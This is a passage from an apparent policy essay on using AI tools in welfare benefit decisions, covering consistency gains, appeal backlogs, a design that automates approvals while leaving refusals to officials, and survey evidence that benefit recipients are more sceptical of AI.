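AI could make decisions more consistent. In Colorado, two officials said that the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Quality reviewers had rated these officials' unaided drafts below their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used the tool. Two people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that such tools may help weaker officials most. Consistency has limits as a goal, though, because an agency that applies one of Yorke's eight set-ups to everyone is consistent even though another equally accurate set-up would have decided many cases differently.

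Well-built automation could also prevent wrongful refusals. People wait for money while understaffed agencies work through backlogs, and Driscoll reports that Nevada had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals in the summer of 2024. In 54% of comparisons in Colorado, quality reviewers preferred the AI's unedited questions to the ones the agency had originally sent, and they preferred the agency's in 31%. Better questions before a decision could spare some claimants an appeal. Software can also check every applicant against every eligibility category, if someone has verified that it loads the right data.

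An agency can get much of this benefit at lower risk by automating approvals and leaving refusals to officials. If the software finds clear evidence that someone qualifies, it pays them the same day. Officials review the remaining cases, and have more time for each because the software has handled the easy ones. A tool like the one in Los Angeles could then check each proposed refusal for missing evidence. Some wrong approvals will slip through, so the agency also has to check a sample of approvals.

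Benefit recipients should have a say in how much accuracy an agency gives up for speed. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Recipients were more sceptical of AI in benefit decisions than other people were. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. The officials who buy these systems may well make the same mistake.
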